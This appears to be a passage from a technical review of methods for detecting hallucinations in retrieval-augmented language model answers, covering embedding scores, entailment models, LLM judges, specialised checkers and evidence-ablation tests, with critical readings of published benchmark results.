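The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that guarantees an error rate under certain conditions. Sinha scores a set of known hallucinations and sets the threshold so that about 5% of them fall below it. With 99 known hallucinations, for example, the threshold would be the fifth-lowest score. A new hallucination of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of scoring below the threshold and going undetected. The guarantee covers only missed hallucinations, not false alarms, and it no longer holds if the answering model starts to make different kinds of errors.

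| Dataset | Source of the hallucinations | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Correct answers to other questions on the same topic | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | False answers written by ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |
| *RAGTruth* | Answers from six language models | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| WikiBio | Biographies written by GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |

Swapped answers were easy to catch because an answer to a different question has little to do with the document. Their average risk score was 0.49, compared with 0.11 for sound answers, and the two groups did not overlap. On HaluEval, the averages were 0.33 for false answers and 0.30 for sound ones, and the detector flagged every sound answer. Replacing the encoder with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large made no difference.

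The 100% false-alarm rate and the missed false answers both result from the same overlap in scores. An operator who cannot withhold every sound answer has to raise the threshold, and the detector then misses every hallucination that scores below it. When Sinha lowered the target from 95% to 80% on HaluEval, the detector missed 19% of the hallucinations and still flagged 90% of the sound answers. Flagging 80% of answers at random would have caught about as many hallucinations with fewer false alarms.

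### Where the "real" hallucinations came from

The false HaluEval answers that Sinha used appear to have been written on instruction, though Sinha describes them as real ChatGPT hallucinations, in contrast to the artificial ones made by swapping answers. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, gave ChatGPT a question, the right answer and a relevant text, and told it to write an answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". ChatGPT wrote false answers in two ways for each question and then selected the more plausible one. In one example, the right answer is U.S. Highway 60 and the false one is U.S. Highway 70. The benchmark also contains 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses with human labels, but Sinha used false answers paired with correct ones, which matches the part written on instruction.

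False answers written on request may differ from correct ones in ways unrelated to truth. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that hallucinated answers in HaluEval tend to be longer than correct ones. A correct answer of one or two words may have low cosine similarity to a whole paragraph because it is short, while a longer false answer can repeat the paragraph's vocabulary. That would explain why Sinha's detector did worse than random flagging.

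It could also explain a result that seems to contradict Sinha's. Marín separated true from false HaluEval answers with an AUROC of 0.94, using only the cosine between answer and question. Marín suspects the embeddings mostly detect traces of a model following an instruction to invent something. To test this, Marín had a person without expert knowledge answer 212 questions from memory and matched the made-up answers to correct ones in length. On HaluEval, the correct answer was closer to the question than the false one in 88% to 97% of pairs, depending on the encoder. On the human answers, this fell to between 69% and 78%. An embedding check can therefore look excellent or useless on HaluEval, depending on which texts it compares.

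The other two datasets contain errors that models made without being told to, but few hallucination-free answers. Sinha's *RAGTruth* test had 65 such answers. The detector flagged 57 of them, so the actual false-alarm rate is probably between 77% and 95%. That is still very high, and only slightly below the share of hallucinations flagged. In the WikiBio set, 92% of the 238 biographies contain hallucinations, which leaves at most about 19 without any, too few for the 50% figure to mean much.

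Sinha also reports that the score's direction reverses between WikiBio and HaluEval, and uses this to argue that GPT-3 and ChatGPT hallucinate differently. But in the published averages, hallucinations have the higher risk score on both datasets, by 0.162 to 0.066 on WikiBio and by 0.332 to 0.302 on HaluEval, though the gap is much smaller on HaluEval. Sinha also read 30 examples from each dataset and found that 73% of the GPT-3 errors were invented facts, while 87% of the ChatGPT errors were subtle rewordings or faulty inferences. This separately supports a difference, but only ChatGPT had been told to be plausible.

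### A language model as judge on the same answers

To check that the HaluEval errors are detectable at all, Sinha gave a language model 200 answers with their documents and asked it to label each answer "faithful" or "hallucination". The model wrongly flagged 7% of the faithful answers. The abstract identifies the model as GPT-4, but it was GPT-4o-mini, which is smaller and cheaper. An appendix gives the false-alarm rate as 11% without explaining the difference.

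The false-alarm rates of 7% for the judge and 100% for the embedding detector are not directly comparable, because the judge caught only 67% of the hallucinations and the embedding detector caught about 95%. Sinha therefore estimated the embedding detector's false-alarm rate at the judge's recall. At that recall, both methods would miss 33 of 100 hallucinations, but out of 100 sound answers the judge would flag about 7 and the embedding detector about 78. The judge gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so the test does not show how many false alarms it would raise if it had to catch 95% of the hallucinations.

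### Evidence Graph Consistency

A single cosine between an answer and a passage may hide one unsupported sentence among several good ones. Shen (2026), in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compares the parts separately. The method draws a graph with one node for the question, one for each retrieved passage and one for each answer sentence of more than ten tokens. It links a passage to the question, to an answer sentence or to another passage if their cosine is at least 0.4. The main measure is coverage:

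coverage = answer sentences linked to at least one passage / all answer sentences in the graph.

The overall score also uses support density (the average share of passages linked to each sentence), connectivity (the share of sentences that a path connects to the question) and isolation (the share with no links, or 1 − coverage):

score = (coverage + support density + connectivity − isolation) / 3.

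A higher score is supposed to indicate a better-grounded answer. Answers B and C would almost certainly get the maximum score of 1, because each is a single sentence that uses the passage's vocabulary, and a cosine similarity of 0.4 is easy to reach. Answer A is too short to enter the graph.

Shen applied the method to the question-answering part of *RAGTruth*, which has 5,767 answers from six models, and reported results on the 875 answers in its test split. Detection was weak, with an AUROC of 0.556 using all the measures and 0.589 using coverage alone. For each model, Shen also subtracted the average score of hallucinated answers from the average score of sound ones, which should give a positive gap. The gap was slightly positive for the three Llama-2 models but negative for Mistral-7B (−0.010), GPT-3.5 (−0.008) and GPT-4 (−0.038), meaning that these three models' hallucinated answers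 scored as better grounded, on average, than their sound ones.

One hallucinated answer explains how to clean under a laptop keyboard without removing the keys. It closely follows the wording of the retrieved passages but adds a step they do not support, and it scores 1.00. Shen concludes that Llama-2 models tend to drift from the evidence when they hallucinate, while GPT models recombine its phrases into unsupported claims.

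The example shows how a miss can arise, but the evidence for a general difference between the models is weak. The test split contains 146 GPT-4 answers, and at the reported hallucination rate of 4.4%, only about six are hallucinated. If one of those six had five sentences and one sentence lost its link to the passages, the group's average would fall by more than 0.03, which is most of the gap. Shen could have used a larger sample, because this score needs no training and the full dataset has about 42 hallucinated GPT-4 answers. The GPT-3.5 result is harder to dismiss because its AUROC of 0.244 is far below 0.5, but it rests on only about 11 hallucinated answers.

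The reversal also depends on the cosine required for a link. These are the gaps that Shen reports at five thresholds:

| Threshold | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-2-70B | Mistral-7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.002 | +0.008 | −0.022 | −0.036 | −0.046 | −0.057 |
| 0.4 | +0.016 | +0.029 | +0.007 | −0.010 | −0.008 | −0.038 |
| 0.5 | +0.031 | +0.074 | +0.027 | +0.025 | +0.048 | −0.023 |
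| 0.6 | +0.037 | +0.092 | +0.041 | +0.094 | +0.102 | +0.019 |
| 0.7 | +0.035 | +0.115 | +0.052 | +0.113 | +0.085 | +0.060 |

At 0.6 and above, all six gaps are positive, as the method intends. Shen presents 0.4 as the best threshold because it is the only one at which the Llama-2 models have positive gaps and the other three have negative ones. Choosing the threshold this way assumes the split it is meant to confirm. Shen also writes that sound and hallucinated answers converge at higher thresholds, but most of the gaps grow. A simpler reading is that 0.4 is too lenient, so almost any sentence on the right subject gets a link.

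Shen also reports that the AUROC rises from 0.556 to 0.669 after reversing the sign of the score for the GPT and Mistral models, and interprets this as hidden diagnostic value. Yet the AUROC is only 0.524 within the Llama-2 group and 0.509 within the GPT and Mistral group. The improvement probably comes from the two groups hallucinating at different rates. At the reported rates, a program that rated every Llama-2 answer as riskier than every other answer, without reading any of them, would reach about 0.64. *Grounding Probes* (2026), which tests classifiers that use a second model's internal activations, describes a milder case of the same effect. Pooling answers from six models raised its AUROC from an average of 0.896 to 0.924, because the models' hallucination rates ranged from 9% to 56%.

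### Do stronger models make errors that lie closer to the source?

Sinha and Shen both suggest that as language models improve, their false answers become harder to distinguish from the evidence. This is plausible, since better models should make fewer crude errors and the remaining ones should be subtler. But Sinha's *RAGTruth* figures are almost the same across model families, with false-alarm rates of 89% for OpenAI's models, 88% for Mistral and 86% for Llama-2. Both studies also use answers from models that date from 2023 or earlier and are far weaker than those in use at the end of 2026.

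Other detectors give mixed results on models of that generation. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) feeds *RAGTruth* answers to a small open model and classifies them by that model's internal activations. With Gemma-2-9B as the small model, the AUROC was 0.849 on answers from GPT-4 and 0.814 on answers from the much weaker Mistral-7B, so GPT-4's errors were no harder to find. In *Grounding Probes*, answers from GPT-4 and ChatGPT were somewhat harder than average, at 0.865 compared with 0.896 for all six models.

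Tests with newer or more varied models favour the claim, but on other tasks. *Variation in Verification* (2025) had 15 language models check solutions written by 15 models of different strengths. The checkers accepted more of the stronger models' wrong solutions, which contained fewer surface errors such as self-contradictions. *HalDec-Bench* (2026) found the same pattern in image captions. Errors by GPT-4o, Gemini 3 and GPT-5 were hard to detect even for leading commercial models, and captioning models that scored higher on an image-reasoning test made errors that were harder to catch. Neither study measures how close a false answer is to a retrieved passage.

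Marín comes closest to a direct measurement on a recent model, having asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, for plausible false answers to the 212 questions that the human volunteer had answered. Claude's false answers were closer to the correct ones, with average cosines of 0.86 to 0.96 across four encoders, compared with 0.72 to 0.92 for the human answers, but the two sets were about equally hard to detect. As with HaluEval, the model wrote its false answers on request, so the cosines show how close its deliberate falsehoods can be to the correct answers and may not apply to its unintended errors.

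Errors that stay close to the correct answer can be easier for some detectors to catch. In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) generated nine types of false answers to questions about company filings and had a language model look for them. The model missed between 5% and 47%, depending on the type. It caught small edits that leave an embedding almost unchanged more often than large rewrites that departed furthest from the correct answer.

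Stronger models may make subtler errors, but they also make fewer, and a reader's risk depends on both the subtlety and the frequency of errors. In the *RAGTruth* data that Shen used, 4.4% of GPT-4's answers contained a hallucination, compared with 51.2% of Llama-2-7B's. A detector that missed every hallucinated answer from GPT-4 would let through about 4 per 100 answers, while one that caught 90% of Llama-2-7B's would let through about 5.

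## Entailment models and LLM judges: reading the claim against the passage

Entailment models and LLM judges check whether the passage implies a claim, which overlap and embedding scores do not. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an example from *RAGTruth* in which someone wanted to know what it typically costs to build another storey onto a home. The answering model replied that the retrieved passages did not give enough information. The reply stays on topic and contains no name or figure to look up, so the simpler checks would probably pass it. But one passage gives a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. An LLM judge found nothing wrong in three separate runs when it received only the answer, but flagged the answer when it also received the passages.

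Three judges assessed a large collection of claims, with and without the documents paired with them. Their balanced accuracy was only 0.57 to 0.59 without the documents and 0.78 to 0.80 with them, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The choice of judge mattered far less than access to the documents, although the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

### Four steps from answer to verdict

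The detector usually begins by splitting the answer into claims. Answer C becomes "Dr Reyes proposed the change" and "Dr Lindqvist approved the change". Some systems also rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, replacing "the change" with "the lower paracetamol limit at Halden Hospital". In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 do both steps for ten detectors. Neither step changed any detector's average score by more than half a point out of 100. But their inputs were already single claims, so the result may not hold for whole paragraphs.

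The next step is to find the evidence for each claim. Kumar and colleagues found that judges given only the most relevant 11% of the source kept 98% of the recall they had with the full text. Mixing the right source with ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by 2 to 5 points. However, selecting evidence can cut necessary context. For example, a snippet of the Halden notice that ended at "from 4 g" would make the old limit look current.

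A classifier then compares the claim with the evidence. An entailment model labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or, if neither applies, neutral, while an LLM judge follows written instructions. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) prints a typical prompt, which includes the question, the evidence and the answer. The prompt defines a hallucinated answer as one with information that is "incorrect, fabricated, or not supported by the evidence", lists reversed findings and added specifics as examples, and requires a one-word verdict.

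Finally, the detector combines the verdicts. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, uses the common formula:

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims,

with a hallucination score of 1 − faithfulness. Its judge may draw on general knowledge as well as the supplied text, so a "supported" claim need not have support in the passage.

Averaging over claims can hide a serious error. If nine of an answer's ten claims are supported and the tenth gives the wrong dose, its faithfulness is 90%, which passes an 80% threshold. Adding ten more true claims would raise the score to 95%, but the dose would still be wrong. A stricter rule flags the answer if any claim fails, and Sinha's entailment score resembles this rule.

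The stricter rule multiplies false alarms. If the classifier wrongly rejects a share f of supported claims, and its errors are independent, it will flag a sound answer of n claims with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If an answer contains ten claims, a false-alarm rate of 1% per claim becomes about 10% per answer, and 5% becomes 40%. A system can limit the damage by marking or removing the rejected claim instead of withholding the whole answer.

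### How shared wording leaks back in

Entailment models can learn from their training examples to work much like overlap checks. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, examined MNLI, a standard training set of sentence pairs. They found 2,158 pairs in which the first sentence contained every word of the second and implied it, and only 261 in which it contained every word but did not imply it. A model could therefore do well in training by answering "entailment" whenever the words matched.

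They built HANS, a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs, to expose this shortcut and two related ones. The shortcuts give the wrong label for half of the pairs. Four models trained on MNLI labelled almost every pair as entailment. On the pairs where that was wrong, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT, the strongest of them, scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors". A detector built on that model would have missed every error of the kind in answer C. Adding HANS-like examples to the training data reduced the problem.

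Later work reports signs of the same shortcut in much larger models. According to *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025), language models lean towards "entailment" when two sentences share more than 80% of their words, and towards "neutral" when they share less than 20%. A detector with these tendencies would miss false claims that reuse the passage's words and raise false alarms on faithful paraphrases. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found that shared wording influences models' internal representations at every depth, even in models trained to represent meaning. This finding doesn't establish how well the models classify, since a representation can reflect wording and still contain enough information for the right verdict.

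Shared wording can also inflate test scores. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a test about Southeast Asian cultures, filtered its examples to reduce the link between word overlap and label. Guessing the label from overlap alone was still right 54% of the time, and 40% on the harder subset, compared with about a third for random guessing among the three labels.

### What seven LLM judges missed in legal claims

*When Citations Mislead* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tests current LLM judges directly. It uses recent decisions of New York's highest court and the short descriptions that lawyers put in brackets after a citation, such as "(holding that …)". A language model wrote 849 supported claims in this style, then produced altered versions with the whole decision in view, keeping to the decision's vocabulary. Of the 3,396 claims in total, half contradict the decision and a quarter add something it does not contain.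 Seven language models each received the full decision and one claim at a time.

| Judge | Recall on unsupported claims | Contradicted claims missed | Absent claims missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.5% | 3.4% | 3.7% | under 1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 96.0% | 1.2% | 9.6% | 1% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 95.6% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.8% | 3.0% | 12.6% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 91.0% | 6.7% | 13.4% | 2% |
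| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% | 9.1% | 11.7% | under 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.8% | 4.4% | 48.8% | 11% |

For recall, an unsupported claim counts as caught if the judge gave it either of the two unsupported labels. The best judges missed about one unsupported claim in 25 and raised hardly any false alarms. Overall accuracy doesn't show where a judge is weak. Llama 3.3 labelled 81% of all claims correctly but accepted nearly half of the claims that had no basis in the decision.

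Some of the contradictions resemble answers B and C. One type replaces a name in the claim with another from the same decision, which would leave an entity-overlap score unchanged. The LLM judges labelled 91% of these correctly on average. Five reached at least 94%, while Llama 3.3 and gpt-oss-120b reached about 80%. The judges did better on reversed outcomes (96%) and altered conditions (97%). The old shortcut therefore no longer causes wholesale failure, but the LLM judges were right only 86% of the time when a claim attributed the majority's view to a dissenting judge or the reverse.

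Invented precedents were the hardest type to label. The judges labelled 72% of them correctly on average, and Llama 3.3 only 24%. Entity overlap can catch this error and takes little compute, so running it alongside the judge could catch some of the cases the judge misses.

Gemini 3 Flash, the top judge, also appears to have written the claims, so its scores may be too high. Some of the "absent" claims are also debatable. For example, one decision cites a traffic offence only by its section number, while the claim describes the offence in words. Several judges accepted the claim, which Demir and Canbaz attribute to legal knowledge from training.

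### Negation

*The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (Seo, Moon and Lim, 2025) tests how LLM judges handle negation. The team had GPT-4o add one "not" to each of 6,257 texts from three hallucination datasets to reverse whether it was true. Three further runs of GPT-4o checked each result. The team kept the 1,950 texts that passed every check and inspected them by hand. Four small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, judged these texts before and after the change.

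Most scores fell sharply on the negated texts. On HaluEval, Llama-3-8B's accuracy dropped from 76.5% to 55.3% for question answering and from 78.3% to 45.0% for dialogue. With step-by-step reasoning and four worked examples, Llama-3-8B still scored only 51.1% on the negated texts across the HaluEval tasks, compared with 69.9% on the originals.

The models erred mainly by flagging faithful texts as hallucinated. The negated HaluEval texts contain equal numbers of hallucinated and faithful examples, so readers can calculate recall and false-alarm rates from the published counts.

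| Judge | Recall on negated hallucinations | False alarms on negated faithful texts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 84% | 87% |
| Llama-3-8B | 70% | 69% |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | 78% | 94% |

None of the four did much better than flagging texts at random.

The test may exaggerate the problem. "Halden's limit is not 4 g" is true, but it is an odd reply to someone who asks what the limit is, and a judge might reject it for that reason. The models are also small. In the legal test, much larger judges caught most reversed outcomes and altered conditions, and catching those errors requires the same kind of reading.

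### Specialised checkers

Small models trained only to check claims can now match much larger general-purpose models at this task. Si and colleagues built one such model, FaithLens, from the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-8B. It takes a document and a claim and returns a verdict with an explanation.

The small model's training data came from DeepSeek-V3.2, which reasoned about document–claim pairs, explained each verdict and labelled the claim. Filtering kept 28,000 of 52,000 examples. In each of these, the label was right, the explanation made the small model more confident of that label, and the example also helped with a varied set of other cases. A second stage of training rewarded correct verdicts and explanations that led an untrained model to the correct verdict. An explanation could earn that reward just by stating the verdict persuasively, so rewarded explanations do not necessarily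 report the evidence behind the verdict.

Si and colleagues tested the result on 12 datasets. The table gives macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, with separate columns for *RAGTruth* and for HoVer, whose claims require facts from several documents.

| Checker | Average of 12 | *RAGTruth* | HoVer | Cost of 1,200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithLens (8B) | 86.4 | 86.8 | 82.9 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | 89.2 | 82.9 | $15.30 |
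| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 84.4 | 85.9 | 80.0 | $1.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0 | 89.1 | 82.6 | $11.40 |
| MiniCheck (7B) | 80.7 | 86.9 | 74.9 | not given |
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 81.8 | 73.6 | $7.30 |

FaithLens and GPT-5.2 score almost the same on average, but GPT-5.2 scores higher on *RAGTruth*, the dataset closest to the systems discussed here. The Llama model averaged 56.3 before the extra training.

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for supported and hallucinated claims, so checkers with similar scores can differ in their recall of hallucinations. Suppose 20 of 100 claims are hallucinated. A checker that catches 14 of them and raises 2 false alarms has a macro-F1 of about 86, as does one that catches 18 and raises 8 false alarms. The first misses 30% of the hallucinations and the second misses 10%. Readers can't tell from these scores which of the two FaithLens resembles.

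Kumar and colleagues, who do report recall, compared a small entailment model that links each claim to its evidence with an LLM judge given the same source. On text that stays close to its source, the entailment model found 92.7% of the errors and the judge 91.5%, and the entailment model raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries, which paraphrase more freely, the entailment model's balanced accuracy was 0.52, barely better than guessing, as one would expect if it still depends partly on shared wording.

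Strong judges can also disagree with people on ordinary material. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that answers students' questions about postponing exams. Three people and GPT-5.4 rated its answers from 0 to 2 for how well the retrieved text supported them. The average ratings were almost identical, at 1.63 and 1.67, but GPT-5.4 matched the human consensus on only 28 of 39 answers (72%), while the three people all agreed on about 90% of the answers.

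### What a judge must do to reject answers B and C

Answer B makes one claim, that Halden's limit is 4 g, and the evidence for checking it is the first sentence of the passage. To reject the claim, a judge has to identify 4 g as the old limit in "lowered from 4 g to 3 g" and treat the answer as a claim about the current limit. It also has to disregard that 4 g is the usual limit elsewhere. A judge that does both should label the claim a contradiction.

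To check answer C, the judge must match each doctor with the right action. The claim splitter must preserve those pairings, because a vague claim such as "Dr Reyes and Dr Lindqvist handled the change" would be supported. Even a careful entailment model may label the two claims neutral, since the passage does not strictly rule out that Dr Reyes also helped propose the change. McCoy and colleagues found the same ambiguity in HANS and merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into a single label, non-entailment. A detector needs the same rule, because one that flags only contradictions could let answer C through.

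Once the judge rejects their claims, both answers score 0% and fail any threshold. But if answer C's two claims appeared in a longer answer with eight correct ones, that answer would score 80% and pass at a threshold of 80%.

### Confident and padded answers

Style can influence a judge even when the facts stay the same. In *Faithful or Fabricated*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of summaries with equivalent content. They then padded one summary with redundant text, or rewrote it in a more assertive tone, and measured how far the verdicts moved towards it.

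| Procedure | Shift towards padded summary | Shift towards confident summary |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict, then a short explanation | 4–11 points | 4–11 points |
| Reasoning by criteria, then verdict | 9–14 points | 8–14 points |
| Evidence first, then scores, then verdict | 0–2 points | 0–2 points |

Judges were more susceptible to an assertive tone when asked to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that such a tone raises scores on criteria such as fluency. When judges gave a direct verdict, 48% to 67% of their explanations echoed the confident style of the altered summary, compared with 18% to 26% under the evidence-first procedure.

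Under that procedure, the judge writes notes with quotations from the texts, cannot change the notes later, and bases its scores on them alone. Its results are stable partly because it often declares ties. The evidence-first judges called 82% to 94% of the pairs equal, while judges that gave direct verdicts almost never did. A tie is the right answer for equivalent summaries, but the experiment does not show whether the procedure would also overlook a real difference.

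These judges chose the better of two summaries, which is a different task from deciding whether a passage supports a claim. The models are also small, and the study reports no confidence intervals. It shows that tone and length can sway some judges, but not how many hallucinations a confident tone would get past a current judge. Requiring evidence appears to help with support verdicts too. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the source sentences and made the judge cite one for every complaint, false complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer.

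People can also give too much credit to work that looks careful. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), annotators judged whether AI agents had completed tasks on websites. One agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set all the right filters but picked a car that was not the cheapest, and an annotator accepted the result because the method looked sound. After reading an automatic verifier's reasons, annotators changed 34 of their verdicts on whether a task had succeeded, 31 of them from success to failure. The explanations evidently exposed overlooked errors, but a persuasive explanation could also mislead, so the higher agreement afterwards is not independent proof that the verifier was right.

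### The captioning score: +6.2% or +2.8%?

The same verifier caught an error that a casual reader would almost certainly miss. The agent was asked to look up an image-captioning model and report its main uses and notable performance comparisons. It opened the paper's abstract, which gives an improvement of 2.8% in CIDEr, a score for how closely machine captions match human ones. Its final answer named the right metric but gave the improvement as 6.2%, a plausible figure.

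The verifier first writes success criteria for the task, before it sees what the agent did. It rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion and extracts evidence from the most relevant ones. It then scores the work twice, once from the agent's text alone and once with the screenshots, and examines any discrepancy. Rosset and colleagues added the text-only pass because a model that can see the screenshots may use them to fill gaps in the agent's claims. When the answer and a screenshot disagree, the screenshot takes precedence.

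An overlap check would also have caught this error, unless the evidence gave 6.2% for some other metric. In that case, a verifier that links each figure to its metric could still catch it.

On 106 tasks labelled by outside annotators, the verifier passed 8% of the failed tasks and wrongly rejected 31% of the successful ones. These figures cover every kind of failure, including false statements. WebVoyager, a simpler verifier, passed 60% of the failures and rejected 12% of the successes when running on GPT-4o. With GPT-5.2, the model behind the more elaborate verifier, it passed 28% and rejected 18%. The stronger model and the more careful procedure each reduced misses but increased false alarms. The outside set is a fairer test than the 140 tasks that the team used during development, on which the more elaborate verifier passed only 1% of failures.

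### Cost and delay

That thoroughness requires many model calls. A typical check of 47 screenshots against three criteria took about 65 calls, though most could run at the same time. Checking a short answer against a passage is much cheaper. At the prices Si and colleagues paid, one check cost about 1.3 cents with GPT-5.2 and less than a hundredth of a cent with FaithLens. Checking ten claims separately with GPT-5.2 would cost about 13 cents, plus the cost of the call that splits the answer into claims. Sending only the most relevant part of the source would reduce the cost.

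Delay depends on the order of the steps. The claim checks can run in parallel, but only after the splitting is done, and the reader waits for the slowest one. FaithLens writes out its reasoning and an explanation before its verdict, so it is slower than a model of the same size that returns only a label. *Two-tiered Encoder-based Hallucination Detection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Wild* (Zimmerman, Tredup and colleagues, 2024) proposes a set of small encoder models for customer-service chat, where delay matters. The models outperformed the existing methods on conversations from four large brands.

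Using several judges does not always give better verdicts than using one. Demir and Canbaz suggest majority voting, but at least four of their seven judges were wrong on 4.7% of the claims, so a majority vote would do worse than Gemini 3 Flash alone, which was wrong on about 3%. Flagging a claim whenever any of the seven rejects it would miss at most 8 of the 2,547 unsupported claims, but it would also flag at least 11% of the supported ones, because Llama 3.3 alone rejects that many.

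## Stored knowledge mistaken for evidence

An LLM judge draws on what it learned in training whenever it checks a claim against a passage. If the claim agrees with that knowledge, the judge may return "supported" even when the passage contradicts the claim or doesn't mention it. This verdict looks the same as one based on the passage.

### Three routes to a miss

On the first route, the claim is true but absent from the passage, like the reason in answer D. The Halden notice doesn't include the hospital's reason for lowering its limit. A judge that learned from medical texts that too much paracetamol damages the liver may accept the answer's reason anyway, which is a miss under the rule of *RAGTruth*. Readers may then mistake that reason for the hospital's own.

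Stored knowledge can also mislead a judge when the passage corrects an older fact and the answer repeats it. Answer B gives the limit as 4 g, which agrees with most of the text about paracetamol that a judge will have been trained on. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the claim that Simona Halep had never won Wimbledon, which was true until she won it in July 2019. A verifier trained on older text could accept the claim even when given an article about her victory.

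On the third route, the verifier has learned the same error as the answering model. Suppose an answer adds that paracetamol works by reducing inflammation, as ibuprofen does. Paracetamol has little effect on inflammation, but people often confuse the two drugs, and both models may have learned the mistake from similar text. The Halden notice doesn't mention inflammation, so nothing in it would show the verifier that the claim is false.

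Language models tend to make the same mistakes. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, cite a comparison of 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. The overlap was greater when the two models came from the same developer, and when both were accurate overall.

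A verifier from another developer may not solve the problem. Pavlíček and colleagues had Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B check 300 claims against the same evidence. Both were wrong on 124 claims, and on 115 of these they gave the same wrong verdict. However, many of the shared errors were probably overly cautious verdicts. Qwen answered "not enough information" for 151 of the 300 claims, and a detector that flags such claims would not miss any hallucinations among them. Judges from different developers can therefore fail together, but the experiment does not measure how often the cause is a falsehood stored in both models.

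### Comparing three verdicts

A tester can find out whether a verifier used the passage by having it check the same claim three times: with the full passage, with the supporting sentence removed, and with no passage. Researchers call removing the sentence "evidence ablation". For answer A, the supporting sentence is the first one in the Halden notice. The rest of the notice only identifies who proposed and who approved a change, so without that first sentence the right verdict is "not enough information".

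| Full passage | Sentence removed | No passage | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | Not enough information | Not enough information | The verdict depended on the sentence |
| Supported | Supported | Supported | The verifier did not need the passage |
| Supported | Supported | Not enough information | The remaining text supports the claim or merely resembles it |
| Supported | Not enough information | Supported | The verifier could have judged from stored knowledge but followed the passage |

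If a verifier still returns "supported" after the only supporting sentence is removed, it did not need that sentence to reach its verdict. The claim is true, but like the reason in answer D, it is now missing from the text. Such a verifier would probably miss similar additions in real answers.

### Verdicts from the claim alone

A model that judges a claim correctly without reading a passage isn't always using knowledge of the world. Schuster and colleagues showed this with FEVER, a collection of about 185,000 claims that people wrote from Wikipedia sentences, each labeled supported, refuted or not enough information. They trained the language model BERT to predict the label from the claim alone. It was right 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same label, and only about 8 points behind a leading system that also read the evidence.

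Much of this success came from how people had written the false claims. Annotators often made a true sentence false by adding a negation, so 83% of the training examples containing "did not" and 90% of those containing "yet to" had the label "refuted". A classifier could learn these cues without any knowledge of the subject.

To estimate the contribution of world knowledge, Schuster and colleagues trained two versions of another claim-only classifier. One started with word vectors learned from a large body of text, which contain some information about the world, and the other started with random vectors. The first scored 57.3% and the second 54.1%, so the learned vectors added about 3 points, while the random version was 21 points above the baseline. They concluded that world knowledge was not the main reason for the classifier's success. That conclusion applies to small classifiers from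 2019, and current language models store far more knowledge.

Later datasets tried to remove the cues. Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, built claims from yes-or-no questions that people had typed into a search engine. Annotators rewrote questions such as "Is sweet Italian sausage the same as mild?" as statements, keeping as many of the original words as possible. This gave them less opportunity to add telltale phrases, but a model may still have stored the answer during training. The most useful test claims are those that stored knowledge cannot settle. For example, Thorne and colleagues point out that "the legal drinking age is 18" is true if the evidence concerns the UK and false if it concerns the US.

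### Removing the evidence in several rounds

In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) removed sentences or small details, such as a date or an adverb, from the evidence while keeping the text fluent. People then judged whether the remaining evidence was still enough to check the claim. Three fact-checking models recognized that information was missing in 63% of cases when a date was removed, but in only 21% when an adverbial modifier was removed. Stored knowledge is only one possible reason for the misses, since a sentence that has lost one word still closely resembles the claim.

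In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) apply the method to larger models and repeat the removal over four rounds. A verifier receives a claim and a list of sentences, returns a verdict, and cites the sentences it relied on. The team then deletes the cited sentences and asks again. In one example, the first sentence of a text supports the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. After that sentence is removed, a verifier may keep its verdict and cite an unrelated sentence, or none.

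They measure how much of the original accuracy remains:

retained accuracy after round r = aᵣ / a₀,

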